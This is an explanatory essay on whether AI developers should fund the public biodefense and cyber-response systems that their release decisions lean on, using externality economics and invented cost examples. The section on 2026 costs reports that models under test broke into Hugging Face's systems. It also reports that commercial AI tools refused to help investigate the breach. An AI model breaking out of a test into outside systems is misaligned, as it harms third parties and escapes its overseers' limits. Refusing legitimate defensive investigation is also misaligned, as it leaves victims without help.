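# Who should pay for the public defenses that AI developers rely on

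## Which public defenses AI release decisions count on, and who pays for them

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. Before offering a new model to customers, the company judges whether people could misuse it for serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. It can release the model even if some danger, called the residual risk, remains after its own protections are in place. Other people deal with that risk, including epidemiologists who notice a strange cluster of illness, firms that sell synthetic DNA and turn away suspicious orders, and government teams that help a hospital recover from a cyberattack. Taxpayers fund most of this work. Developers contribute as ordinary taxpayers and, in some cases, as donors, but nobody bills them for it. Whether developers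 should be billed is a question of public finance and tort law as much as of AI policy, and the first step in answering it is to establish how far release decisions depend on defenses that the developer neither runs nor funds.

### How a developer decides to release a model

Developers publish the rules they follow in documents usually called safety frameworks. Companies use different terms but follow much the same sequence, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all four companies belong, describes in two stages. The developer first tests whether a model has abilities that could enable severe harm, for example by giving substantial help with chemical or biological weapons. If it does, the developer applies safeguards, evaluates how well they work and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

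OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the most detail on how this works in practice. Evaluators test a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, to see what a determined attacker could extract. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it meaningfully helps a novice create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse before release: refusals that resist manipulation, monitoring that catches abusive users, or limits on who gets access. Staff describe these safeguards and estimate the remaining risk in a report, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework, so these rules may soon change.

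OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, was written to satisfy Californian and European Union rules. It commits the company not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures reduce that risk. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that estimates the risk left after its own mitigations and explains whether the benefits of its models justify that risk. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

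Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has the same structure, with separate steps for inherent risk, mitigation, residual risk and the decision to accept it. Google DeepMind (2025) said it would make a model generally available only after a corporate governance body had approved a safety case, a reviewable argument that the company had reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers catastrophic risks in chemistry and biology, in cybersecurity, and from loss of control over AI systems. Public defenses against misuse mainly address the chemical, biological and cybersecurity risks.

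### Credit for a defense and dependence on it

Outside defenses can bear on this judgment in two ways. A developer gives a defense explicit credit when it lowers its risk estimate because the defense exists. It merely depends on the defense when actual harm would rise if the defense failed, whether or not its assessment mentions the defense.

A simple product makes the relation plain. Let N be the number of attempted attacks a year that use the model, s the share that get past the developer's safeguards, d the share of those that outside defenses fail to stop, and L the average harm from an attack that goes through. The expected harm in a year is

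R = N × s × d × L

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten attempts, one in ten gets past the safeguards, outside defenses stop half of those that do, and a successful attack does 100 units of harm. Then R is 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 100, or 50. If the outside defenses collapsed, d would rise from 0.5 to 1 and R would double to 100, although the developer had changed nothing. Some defenses reduce L instead. For example, an outbreak does less harm if doctors catch it early. A developer gives outside defenses explicit credit when its own estimate uses a d below 1 or an L that assumes a competent response, but it can depend on them even if its estimate leaves them out.

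OpenAI came close to explicitly crediting public defenses when it moved nuclear and radiological capabilities out of the categories it tracks most closely. It cited the classified status of the necessary expertise and physical barriers such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material. States maintain most of those barriers. OpenAI did not quantify them, and it promised more research on nuclear risk, but it plainly considered other institutions' controls when deciding where to direct its own effort.

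In the same document, OpenAI also takes outside defenses into account when it sets the criteria for tracking a danger. One of its five criteria is that the harm must be immediate, or inevitable because no feasible measures exist to remedy it. A slower harm that society could remedy would therefore fail the test, and someone other than OpenAI would usually have to provide the remedy. OpenAI also measures biological and cybersecurity dangers against what defenders outside the company can do. In biology, it describes the most serious level of capability, at which a model could help an expert create a novel agent, as one that could cause millions of deaths "with few available societal safeguards." In cybersecurity, it worries that a capable model could upset the balance between offense and defense.

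OpenAI's advisory group decides whether safeguards are sufficient based on the model's capability, the associated threat, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and the baseline risk from other companies' models. These factors don't include the state of disease surveillance or cyber response. The framework does commit OpenAI to contribute to pandemic preparedness at the highest level of biological capability, and to cyberdefense policies and tools at the "High" level in cybersecurity, but it doesn't specify an amount or a recipient for either.

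Anthropic makes a comparable promise for models that could substitute for scarce weapons expertise. It will identify the most worrying threat pathways, draft policy recommendations for early detection and response, and share them with policymakers. This gives advice to the people who run the defenses but leaves them to pay for those defenses. Anthropic also recommends that developers across the industry argue convincingly that their users will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. The likelihood that users cause such harm, rather than only attempt it, depends partly on whether anyone besides the developer can stop them.

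The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to treating outside defenses as part of a developer's own safety measures. Its report on mitigations states that the acceptability of residual risk depends partly on "the broader risk landscape," which could include the strength of public defenses. It lists "supporting ecosystem mitigations" as one of five types of protective measures, alongside training a model to refuse and controlling who may use it. The Forum suggests that developers share threat models, report novel threats to the authorities, and support wastewater monitoring, protective equipment, DNA synthesis screening and tools that find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. But it says only that developers "can" or "could" do these things, and notes that they will often not be the primary actor. For estimating residual risk, it suggests using data on how robust the safeguards are and expert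 estimates of who the attackers might be, but does not propose including outside defenses in the estimate.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more direct at a company science event in June 2026. He said that pharmaceutical companies have their own protocols for dangerous material and that "we can piggyback on those protocols." The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, a Financial Times article about AI and biological weapons, quotes the remark in a passage on access programs for vetted scientists. Amodei was speaking of drug companies' private safety rules, not public agencies, so the remark alone doesn't establish that developers rely on public defenses, but it does show a developer planning its access rules around protections that others built.

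A developer that doesn't mention outside defenses may be assuming that they stop nothing, which would make its estimate of the risk too high and its release decision cautious. Outsiders can rarely tell whether it is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. Several companies have revised their frameworks since then. But as long as "acceptable" has no number, nobody outside the company can work out from it what the company assumed about hospitals or synthesis firms. The thresholds also assume that public defenses are working. OpenAI's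 definition of systemic risk includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths in a single incident, and whether an outbreak kills 20 people or 2,000 depends a good deal on how soon a health department notices it.

Dependence, then, is well established, because it follows from how attacks unfold. Explicit credit is scarce, and nobody has published a figure for it.

### Public health

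OpenAI's biological tests follow five stages in creating a threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Public health agencies mostly act after a pathogen's release. Doctors and laboratories report unusual cases, technicians test sewage for pathogens, and investigators trace contacts and try to establish whether an outbreak is natural. These measures shorten the time an infection spreads unnoticed and get treatment and vaccines to people sooner, but they don't prevent a release.

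In the United States, the main federal public health body is the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which works with state and local health departments. In Britain, it is the UK Health Security Agency. General taxation funds nearly all of their work. Congress gave the CDC about $9.2 billion for fiscal 2024, and Britain's 2023 Biological Security Strategy put government spending on biological security at around £1.5 billion a year. These figures are out of date and indicate only scale. They also cover far more than defense against deliberate attacks, since the CDC's budget includes work on chronic disease and routine vaccination, and the same laboratory may test for both measles and anthrax.

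A single attack can add a great deal to these routine costs. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people and led to one of the largest investigations in the FBI's history, all at public expense.

It is unclear how much protection the existing system offers against a new pathogen. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard biosecurity study by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), calls on the United States to set legal requirements for the coverage and speed of biological monitoring and to expand sequencing that can detect pathogens nobody was looking for. It also proposes a Biological Early Warning Trust Fund with multiyear funding, automatic emergency funding, and matching grants for states and localities. A developer that counted on rapid detection of an engineered virus would be relying on a capacity that these researchers think the country still has to build. David Relman, a Stanford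 microbiologist, told the Financial Times that scientists and policymakers were "unprepared" for such threats, though he added that experts do not yet agree on how much risk AI poses in biology.

Developers have trouble measuring what they pass on. Steph Guerra of the think tank RAND pointed out in the same article that nobody can test a biological attack from end to end, because that would require building the weapon. In cybersecurity, by contrast, a company can run the attack on isolated machines.

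### Screening of DNA synthesis orders

Synthesis companies make DNA and RNA to order, chiefly for research laboratories. A would-be attacker who cannot obtain a pathogen from nature or a laboratory may try to buy its genetic material from one of these companies. Screening is meant to stop the purchase. The company compares the ordered sequence with those of known dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. In OpenAI's scheme, this defense acts at the second stage, acquisition. An attacker can avoid screening by ordering from a company that does not do it or by using a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that lets a laboratory make its own DNA. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the law to require screening of both customers and sequences, and identity checks on buyers of these machines.

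This defense is paid for differently from public health. The companies bear much of the cost, which comes from software, specialist staff to examine doubtful orders, delays and lost sales. They can recover some of it through higher prices, which laboratories often pay out of research grants. American companies currently screen orders voluntarily, with little government funding.

In June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI signed a letter asking Congress to make sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen their orders and record what they sold and to whom, so that investigators can trace a weapon back to its purchase. The letter's premise is that AI may erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach. Two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, organized the letter, and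 the newspaper Mint reported that dozens of specialists in the life sciences, biotechnology and national security also signed it. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026, would require screening of orders and customers, with an exemption for materials that are clearly harmless.

The letter is good evidence that leading developers think the capabilities of their own products make screening more important, but it does not show that any of them relied on screening when they approved a particular model. The cost of complying with the mandate would fall first on the synthesis companies, which do not appear to object. Two of them, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, also signed the letter. They have a commercial reason to want a mandate, because companies that already screen bear an expense that competitors that don't screen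 avoid, and a law would make both bear it.

### Cyber response

Cyber defenders work before, during and after an attack. They find software flaws and press owners to fix them, warn likely targets, cut intruders off from networks, and help restore systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) leads this work for the civilian side of the US government. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, leads it. Congress gave CISA about $2.9 billion for fiscal 2024. The intelligence agencies' shared budget funds the British centre. More broadly, the UK government's National Cyber Strategy of 2022 set aside £2.6 billion over three years for cybersecurity and for replacing old government computer systems. These figures, like those for public health, only indicate scale.

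Public money covers a smaller share of cyber defense than of disease control. A company under attack generally hires its own specialists, software makers write the patches, and insurers reimburse some of the losses. Government teams concentrate on public bodies, critical infrastructure, and warnings that everyone can use.

Developers also spend heavily on their own defenses. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead. OpenAI pays for that and has every reason to weigh the cost against the benefit, but the public pays when a government response team has to work an extra week.

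### Public goods and externalities

Economists call a service a public good if it benefits people whether or not they pay for it and one more person can use it at no extra cost. A street lamp, for example, lights the way for every passer-by, and its owner cannot charge them for the light. Private firms tend to supply too few public goods because most beneficiaries can wait for someone else to pay. Wastewater monitoring and published warnings about software flaws fit the definition closely. A cyber-response team fits it less well, because a team rebuilding one hospital's network cannot be at another hospital on the same day.

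An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on others and is not reflected in what the party causing it pays or receives. A bar that plays loud music late at night imposes one on its neighbors if it doesn't compensate them for their lost sleep. Externalities are distinct from public goods. Street lighting is a public good even if no one causes any harm, and the bar's noise is an externality even if the town provides no services. Taxpayer funding of disease surveillance is therefore not enough to show that AI developers impose a cost on taxpayers. They do so only if a release adds to the harm or to the defenders' work and the developer does not pay for what it added.

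## The case that unpaid reliance is an externality

A factory owner pays for his coal but not for the soot on his neighbors' washing, so he has a reason to save coal but none to limit his smoke. His customers also buy more of his goods than they would if the price covered the damage. Arthur Pigou, a British economist, built a general theory on this observation in 1920. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) traces the modern idea of an externality to Pigou, who used smoke as an example but never used the word "externality".

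Pigou's remedy, in suitable cases, was a tax, ideally equal to the harm done by one more unit of the activity. An owner considering a cleaner furnace then compares its price with the tax it would save him, and buys it if it costs less than the damage it prevents. This works even if the neighbors receive none of the money, because the tax changes the owner's decision.

For a frontier developer, releasing a capable model corresponds to running the factory, and a safeguard, such as stricter vetting of customers, corresponds to the cleaner furnace. The comparison is imperfect. Smoke does harm every day, whereas the harm from a release is an expected value, the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage. An attacker also stands between the developer and the harm, and most people would blame the attacker first. But a bill may lead a developer to make an attack less likely to succeed, while it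 won't deter someone who plans mass murder.

Private bargaining can't supply the missing price either. The factory's neighbors could in principle pool their money to pay the owner to buy the furnace, but the future victims of a biological attack can't make the developer a similar offer because they don't know they will be victims.

### How writers on AI have used the argument

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, applied this reasoning to developers who publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run and alter it. They wanted such developers to carry liability insurance against catastrophes, which they thought would move the cost of a potential deliberate pandemic from taxpayers to the companies that create the risk.

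*Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) made a similar argument about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Pan and Cheng wrote it after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model that people could run on their own hardware, where DeepSeek could not watch for misuse or enforce its safeguards. They compared the resulting danger to industrial pollution and suggested a global tax that would rise with a model's assessed contribution to these risks. The revenue could pay for the extra monitoring and enforcement that governments would need to keep the public as safe as before.

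Faivre and Cen cover a much wider range of harms, from electricity prices to lost jobs, but they include cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse. They argue that when a release makes attacks easier, the costs fall mainly on victims and institutions, and developers do not fully count those costs when deciding what to release and to whom. They add that the risk of a catastrophe imposes costs on society even if the catastrophe never happens, because people take precautions against it.

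None of these writers measured the cost. They inferred it from the fact that the developer earns the revenue while other people suffer the attack. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) explicitly assumes, in its advice to regulators, that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. The inference also assumes that a release adds to the expected harm. If a competitor already sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, one more release may add little.

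The argument does not require developers to be careless, and they do spend money on safeguards. Customers and employees may leave a company whose model helped a terrorist, and a regulator may step in. But there is an externality if a developer turns down a further safeguard as too expensive when it would have been worth its price once everyone's costs were counted.

### Victims' losses, response costs and crowding cost

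An attack can cause losses for people with quite different relationships to the developer. Victims' losses include deaths, illness, lost income, interrupted business and the money they spend on their own recovery. Victims bear these losses unless an insurer, the attacker or the developer compensates them.

Response costs are what public bodies spend on a particular threat or incident, and taxpayers bear them. The FBI's investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters is an example. Some response costs come before any attack, as when a health department buys extra sequencing machines because it expects engineered pathogens. But the ordinary budget of a laboratory that already tests for measles is not a cost of AI. Pan and Cheng's standard is useful here because it counts only the additional spending needed to keep safety at its earlier level.

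Crowding cost is the harm done when one incident uses up response capacity that others need. If a response team is busy at one hospital, patients at a second hospital are harmed by the wait, and no agency's accounts record that harm. Blackstone, Buck and colleagues, in *The Disturbance Model and Congestion in Emergency Response*, treat police response as a shared resource that becomes congested as demand rises. In their model, the police cannot be sure which calls are genuine. Biological threats raise the same difficulty. After the anthrax letters, public laboratories had to test thousands of suspicious powders that proved harmless.

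Repaying the government does not remove the crowding cost. In *Tort Liability and the Risk of Discriminatory Government*, Guttel and Porat count this cost as part of a total harm that typically far exceeds what the responding agency spends. However, adding the crowding cost to response costs risks counting the same harm twice, because if the state hires enough extra teams that nobody has to wait, response costs rise and the crowding cost falls to zero.

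### A safeguard that is worth buying but goes unbought

The effect of leaving some costs unpaid is easiest to see in figures. All those that follow are invented.

Suppose that a model creates a 1 percent chance each year of a serious attack. With public defenses, the attack would cost victims $20 billion and the state $5 billion. Without them, the state would spend nothing and victims would lose $50 billion. The developer can buy a safeguard for $110 million a year that cuts the annual chance of an attack to 0.5 percent. This example ignores crowding cost for now and assumes that the courts would make the developer compensate victims in full.

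With public defenses, an attack costs society $25 billion. The safeguard cuts the yearly chance of an attack by half a percentage point, so it saves society 0.005 × $25 billion, or $125 million a year. That is $15 million more than the safeguard costs, so it is worth buying. But the developer expects to pay only for the victims' losses. It would save 0.005 × $20 billion, or $100 million a year, which is less than the safeguard costs, so it turns the safeguard down.

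| Whose costs count | Cost of one attack | Yearly saving from the safeguard | Worth $110 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society, with public defenses | $25 billion | $125 million | Yes |
| Developer liable only to victims | $20 billion | $100 million | No |
| Developer liable to victims and the state | $25 billion | $125 million | Yes |
| Developer liable to nobody | $0 | $0 | No |
| Society, without public defenses | $50 billion | $250 million | Yes |

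Public defenses change how much precaution makes sense. In a country without them, the safeguard would save $250 million a year, so even a version that cost $180 million would be worth buying. That version would be a waste of money in a country that has them. A developer that turns it down because epidemiologists and response teams are already in place is doing what a sensible planner would want, just as the residents of a town with a good fire service don't each need a fire engine.

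So a developer isn't at fault for taking less care than it would if the CDC did not exist. The distortion comes from the developer ignoring the $25 million of yearly savings that would go to the state. In the example, this affects only safeguards that cost between $100 million and $125 million, because the developer would buy cheaper ones anyway and more expensive ones aren't worth having.

Public defenses also reduce the damages the developer expects to pay from $500 million a year to $200 million, while the state expects to spend $50 million a year on the response. Taxpayers may reasonably resent this, but their complaint is about fairness and would remain even if the developer bought every safeguard worth buying. A flat yearly fee would address that complaint without changing any decision about safety, because the developer would owe the same amount whatever safeguards it bought.

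Ordinary taxes don't close the gap either. If the developer paid a thousandth of all tax revenue, it would pay $5 million of the $5 billion response. Halving the chance of an attack would save it $25,000 a year in tax, which is too little to affect a decision about a $110 million safeguard.

### When the developer pays less, or others lose more

The same reasoning works with other numbers. Let V stand for victims' losses, G for response costs, K for crowding cost, and Δ for the reduction in the yearly chance of an attack. Let λ be the share of victims' losses that the developer expects to pay. A safeguard that costs C is worth buying if

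C < Δ × (V + G + K)

but the developer has a financial reason to buy it only if

C < Δ × λ × V

The saving that the developer ignores is the difference between the two right-hand sides:

Δ × [(1 − λ) × V + G + K]

The example set λ at 1, which is generous to the developer. The developer might instead expect to pay a tenth of the victims' losses, perhaps because few victims could prove their case or because the damages would exceed everything it owned. The safeguard would then save the developer $10 million a year, and the developer would ignore another $115 million in savings, made up of $90 million in victims' losses and $25 million in public spending. Billing the developer for the public response would raise its saving to $35 million, still far below the safeguard's price. If victims go largely uncompensated, the cost of public defenses is the smaller part of the problem, and charging developers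 for that alone would change little.

Crowding widens the gap by raising the safeguard's value to society. If an attack also caused $2 billion of harm to people who needed the same responders, the safeguard would save society $135 million a year. A developer that fully repaid victims and the state would save only $125 million, so it would still reject a safeguard that cost $130 million, even though society would gain from it.

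Unpaid costs can also affect whether a developer releases a model at all. In the original example, without crowding and with victims fully compensated, suppose that customers value the model at $230 million a year and that the developer captures all of this in its prices. Without the safeguard, the developer expects to pay $200 million in damages and keep $30 million, so it releases the model. But society bears $250 million of expected harm for $230 million of benefit. Adding the safeguard wouldn't make the release worthwhile, because the safeguard and the remaining harm together cost $235 million. A developer that faced the whole cost would hold the model back or look for a cheaper way to make it safe.

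That result depends on nobody else benefiting. Suppose the model also brings outsiders $20 million a year, for instance through medical research that the developer can't charge for. Releasing it with the safeguard would then be worth $15 million a year to society. A developer that had to pay for every harm but received nothing for these benefits would wrongly keep the model off the market.

This is a serious objection to charging for harms alone. Pan and Cheng partly anticipate it. They regard AI's potential contribution to security against these weapons as underpriced, and they would give developers credit for supplying money or tools to people who work on the problem. But the objection is weaker against the safeguard. However large the outside benefits are, the safeguard prevents $125 million of harm for $110 million, so society should want the developer to buy it unless it interferes with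 useful work.

### Why better public defenses can weaken precaution

So far we have treated the public defenses as fixed. But governments decide how much to spend on them, and that decision can affect how careful private parties are. *Optimal Fire Departments* (Orszag and Stiglitz, 2002) studies this effect with a model of a town with two houses and a fire department.

Each owner in the model decides how fireproof to make a house by weighing construction costs against the expected loss from fire. Fire can spread from one house to the other, and a fire department busy with one fire may fight another less well, which is a crowding cost. Each owner ignores the danger to the neighbor's house, so both build less safely than would be best for the town. A better fire department reduces the damage from any fire, and the owners respond by building even less safely.

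With the houses as they are, spending a little more on the fire department always looks worthwhile to the town planner. But the planner holds back, because a better department would lead the owners to take less care, which would increase the risk to their neighbors. If harm did not spread from house to house, the planner would have no reason to hold back. The owners would still take less care when the department improved, but that would be a sensible saving.

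Orszag and Stiglitz apply their result to terrorism and contagious disease, two areas where governments provide protection and private precautions also protect other people. The result extends naturally to AI developers. Given developers' current safeguards, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues may be right to ask for more disease surveillance. But the extra surveillance could lead developers to do less to prevent harm themselves, and a government that ignored this would overestimate the benefit.

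Whether better public defenses would make a developer less careful depends on what the developer stands to lose. A homeowner who builds carelessly may lose the house, but a developer suffers little direct damage from an attack on someone else. Better defenses therefore affect its incentives mainly by reducing the damages it expects to pay, or by allowing a riskier model to pass the developer's own test of acceptable risk. If the developer expects to pay no damages anyway, better defenses can't further weaken its incentive to avoid them. Its safeguards then depend on other motives, such as protecting its reputation.

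In the fire model, if the town could observe and regulate every feature of a house that affects fire risk, it could require the right ones and reach the best outcome without charging anyone. An externality is therefore a reason to correct a developer's decisions, but a rule requiring the right safeguards could do this as well as a payment if the regulator knew which safeguards to require.

### Costs that others bore in 2026

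In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers to share. OpenAI said the models' actions were unintended and arose during internal cybersecurity evaluations. This accident is the clearest recent example of others doing the work when an AI system causes trouble outside the company that built it. It isn't evidence of how OpenAI takes public defenses into account when it approves a release, because no customer misused a product and the relevant decision was how to run a test.

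Hugging Face did much of that work with its own resources. *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that the company first tried commercial AI tools, which refused to process the relevant code because they could not distinguish an investigation from an attack. The company then ran GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own systems to review more than 17,000 actions and help contain the breach.

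OpenAI could not help at first because it did not know it was involved. Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’*, relaying a Reuters report, put the intrusion between July 11 and July 13. By the time OpenAI realized its agent was responsible, the threat was over and the FBI knew about the attack. OpenAI and Hugging Face reportedly began to discuss it only around July 20.

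Hugging Face's staff time and computing count as victims' losses, since the company spent its own money to deal with an attack on itself. Any time the FBI spent on the case is a response cost, which American taxpayers bore. If FBI agents put other work aside, the people waiting for that work bore a crowding cost. The press reports give no figures for any of these losses or costs.

The one large sum they contain is the $100 million worth of computing power that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to commit so that researchers could build better cyber defenses. He also asked OpenAI to publish full records of what the agents had done. Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, reported on July 27 that OpenAI had agreed to neither request. Delangue wanted a contribution to future defenses that many organizations could use, not repayment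 of what the intrusion had cost his company, and Hugging Face did not sue.

Security researchers disagreed about the lesson of the incident. Delangue called it the first cyberattack by an autonomous agent, while Jacobs reported that others pointed to human error in setting up the test environment. Human error would fit the externality argument well, because OpenAI could then have spared others the cost by taking more care. In a case of deliberate misuse, an outside attacker would share the responsibility, and the victim might never learn which company's model the attacker had used.

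Some costs arise without any accident or misuse. Many widely used programs are open source, meaning anyone may use and modify the code, and volunteers maintain a good deal of it. When someone uses an AI model to find a flaw in such a program, a maintainer has to check the report, write a correction and distribute it without breaking software that depends on the old version. False reports also take time to check. Whoever runs the search pays for the computing, but the maintainer supplies the labor. Faivre and Cen include spending on stronger security among the costs that more capable models impose on others. There is also a positive externality, because a corrected flaw protects every user of the program. Cost estimates rarely include volunteers' hours because volunteers don't bill for them.

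Estimates of what AI incidents might cost in total are still very broad. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) cites scenarios whose costs range from millions of dollars to billions or more, based on analogies with past cyberattacks, accidents and natural disasters. Jackson focuses on how much of AI's benefit a country keeps after paying for such incidents, and mostly sets aside how gains and losses are distributed within it. A country could have a large net gain by that measure while its hospitals and taxpayers bore costs that developers did not pay.

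To put a price on one model's release, a government would need figures specific to that model, including the chance that it leads to an attack, the resulting public expense, and how much another safeguard would reduce that chance. Faivre and Cen acknowledge that these figures are hard to obtain, since nobody can easily forecast which capabilities attackers will exploit or who the attackers will be.

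## The case for paying for defenses out of general taxation

Governments can pay for disease surveillance and cyber response out of ordinary taxes, as most do now, even if they can't put a price on the release of a particular model. Supporters of this arrangement can accept that AI may cause harm and think that the public would want the same defenses anyway, or that developers are the wrong people to bill. They draw on public finance, on writers on AI who want governments to invest in resilience, and on a line of American court decisions about fires, derailments and plane crashes.

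### Defenses that the public would need anyway

Most of what a health agency watches for has nothing to do with AI. A laboratory that sequences viruses from sewage can detect both a new influenza strain from a poultry farm and one that a terrorist designed with a chatbot's help. DNA synthesis screening can stop a buyer who learned his biology at university, and a team that restores a hospital's network does much the same work whether or not the intruder used a language model. If every frontier developer closed tomorrow, a sensible government would keep nearly all of these services. Because everyone benefits from them, there is a good case for funding them through general taxation.

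This argument is strongest for services that already exist. It is weaker for extra capacity bought because of AI, although sequencing machines bought to find engineered pathogens will help with influenza too.

The blame for an attack also seems to belong to the attacker rather than the developer. Someone who releases a pathogen or locks a hospital's files commits a crime, while the developer sold a general-purpose tool that many other people use lawfully. Hardware stores aren't charged for the policing of burglaries committed with crowbars they sold. But attackers are often dead, abroad, unidentified or unable to pay the damages a court could award. Blaming them rarely produces any money, so the cost still has to fall on taxpayers, victims or the developer.

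One argument for general taxation is that developers, like everyone else, already pay for their share of public protection through their taxes. Guttel and Porat find this unconvincing for careless taxpayers, and ask why someone whose negligence has increased public spending should pay no more than someone who has done nothing wrong. This objection is weaker for a developer that has already bought every safeguard worth buying.

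### Coase and the cheaper precaution

The economist Ronald Coase challenged Pigou's approach in his 1960 article "The Problem of Social Cost". One of his examples was a London confectioner whose machinery disturbed the doctor next door. The noise became a problem only after the doctor built a consulting room against the confectioner's kitchen. Stopping the machinery would spare the doctor but harm the confectioner. Coase therefore called the problem reciprocal, and thought the useful question was which harm was more serious. If the neighbors could bargain at no cost, they would find the most valuable arrangement whichever of them the law favored.

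The future victims of an attack can't bargain with a developer, so it matters where the law places the burden. Lawyers drawing on Coase have argued that it should fall on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply, which may be the public.

In the earlier invented example, a $110 million safeguard halves a 1 percent yearly chance of an attack that would cost society $25 billion. If better screening of DNA orders would also halve the chance, for only $40 million a year, society should buy the screening first. The chance of an attack would then be 0.5 percent, and adding the safeguard would cut it to 0.25 percent. That would save 0.0025 × $25 billion, or $62.5 million, which is less than the safeguard costs, so the developer would be right not to buy it.

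The calculation can help us decide who should act, but not who should pay, because the government could arrange the screening and send the developer the bill. That answer would also change if the safeguard cost $30 million, and in many cases the best plan combines public and private precautions. Anyone who claims that either the public or the developer is the cheaper avoider needs figures for both.

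Coase's point does show a weakness in making developers pay for everything. A hospital that expected a developer to repay all its losses would have less reason to install security updates, even if updates were the cheapest protection.

Developers can also argue that their products help defenders. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes how scientists could use AI to notice biological threats earlier and develop countermeasures faster. In the first section's invented example, ten attempted attacks a year led to an expected harm of 50. Suppose a new model raises the number of attempts to 12 but helps defenders so much that only 40 percent of attacks get past them, instead of half. Expected harm falls to 12 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 100, or 48. Billing the developer for the two extra attempts alone would mean charging it for a release that had made people slightly safer.

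Defenders pay for many of the models they use, so developers already earn something from helping them. But a hospital that uses a model to stop an intruder may also protect its suppliers and patients, whom the developer can't charge. Like the unpriced medical research in the earlier example, these benefits should be subtracted from any charge on the developer, but they don't excuse it from adopting a worthwhile safeguard.

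### Public investment in resilience

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader case for public defenses in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The essay responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI dangerous enough to justify government restrictions on what companies can sell. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions gain little time, because models anyone can download are only a few months behind the most capable ones. They would rather invest in resilience, a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm.

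Supporters of tax funding draw their main evidence from the history of computer security. Internet worms once did billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers brought down leading shopping sites. The remedy was better defenses rather than restricted access to computers. Software makers improved browsers and operating systems, distributed fixes more effectively and rewarded outsiders who reported flaws. Automated tools for finding flaws became free for anyone to use, and they favored defenders, who had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

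Kapoor and Narayanan want to extend this kind of protection to schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. In biology, they propose better screening of synthesis orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and exercises in which trusted experts look for gaps. All of this would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

The history is better evidence that defenses can catch up with new methods of attack than that taxpayers should pay for them, because software companies did much of the work on their own products. Kapoor and Narayanan argue against restrictions in their essay, but a charge would leave developers free to release what they liked. Their objection to putting the burden on companies that make tools, instead of on people who misuse them, still applies to a charge. They also object to emergency powers that bypass the normal process of government, but Congress could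 impose a charge through that process.

They acknowledge that the main weakness of relying on public money is that resilience requires legislators to appropriate funds and many agencies to work together. They call the government's record so far "underwhelming." General taxation can supply a stable budget only if Congress votes for one.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law published on June 2, 2026, also calls for more public investment. Its third part argues that public institutions and defenses must improve along with AI because no system of testing can eliminate every risk. It asks policymakers to invest in biodefense, cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and rapid response to limit the damage from misuse, wherever a threat comes from. It doesn't specify an amount or a source of money. The blueprint would preserve accountability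 for severe harms and opposes blanket exemptions from liability, so it is compatible with charging developers for defenses, though it doesn't propose doing so.

Khan (2026) examined the blueprint line by line in a commentary of the same title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan most sharply criticizes OpenAI for defining safety so narrowly that it "routes the burden to government" and away from developers. The definition covers catastrophic risks but leaves out privacy, discrimination and fraud, which impose continuing compliance costs on companies that sell products. Khan considers the choice defensible, because catastrophes are the gravest danger, but also convenient.

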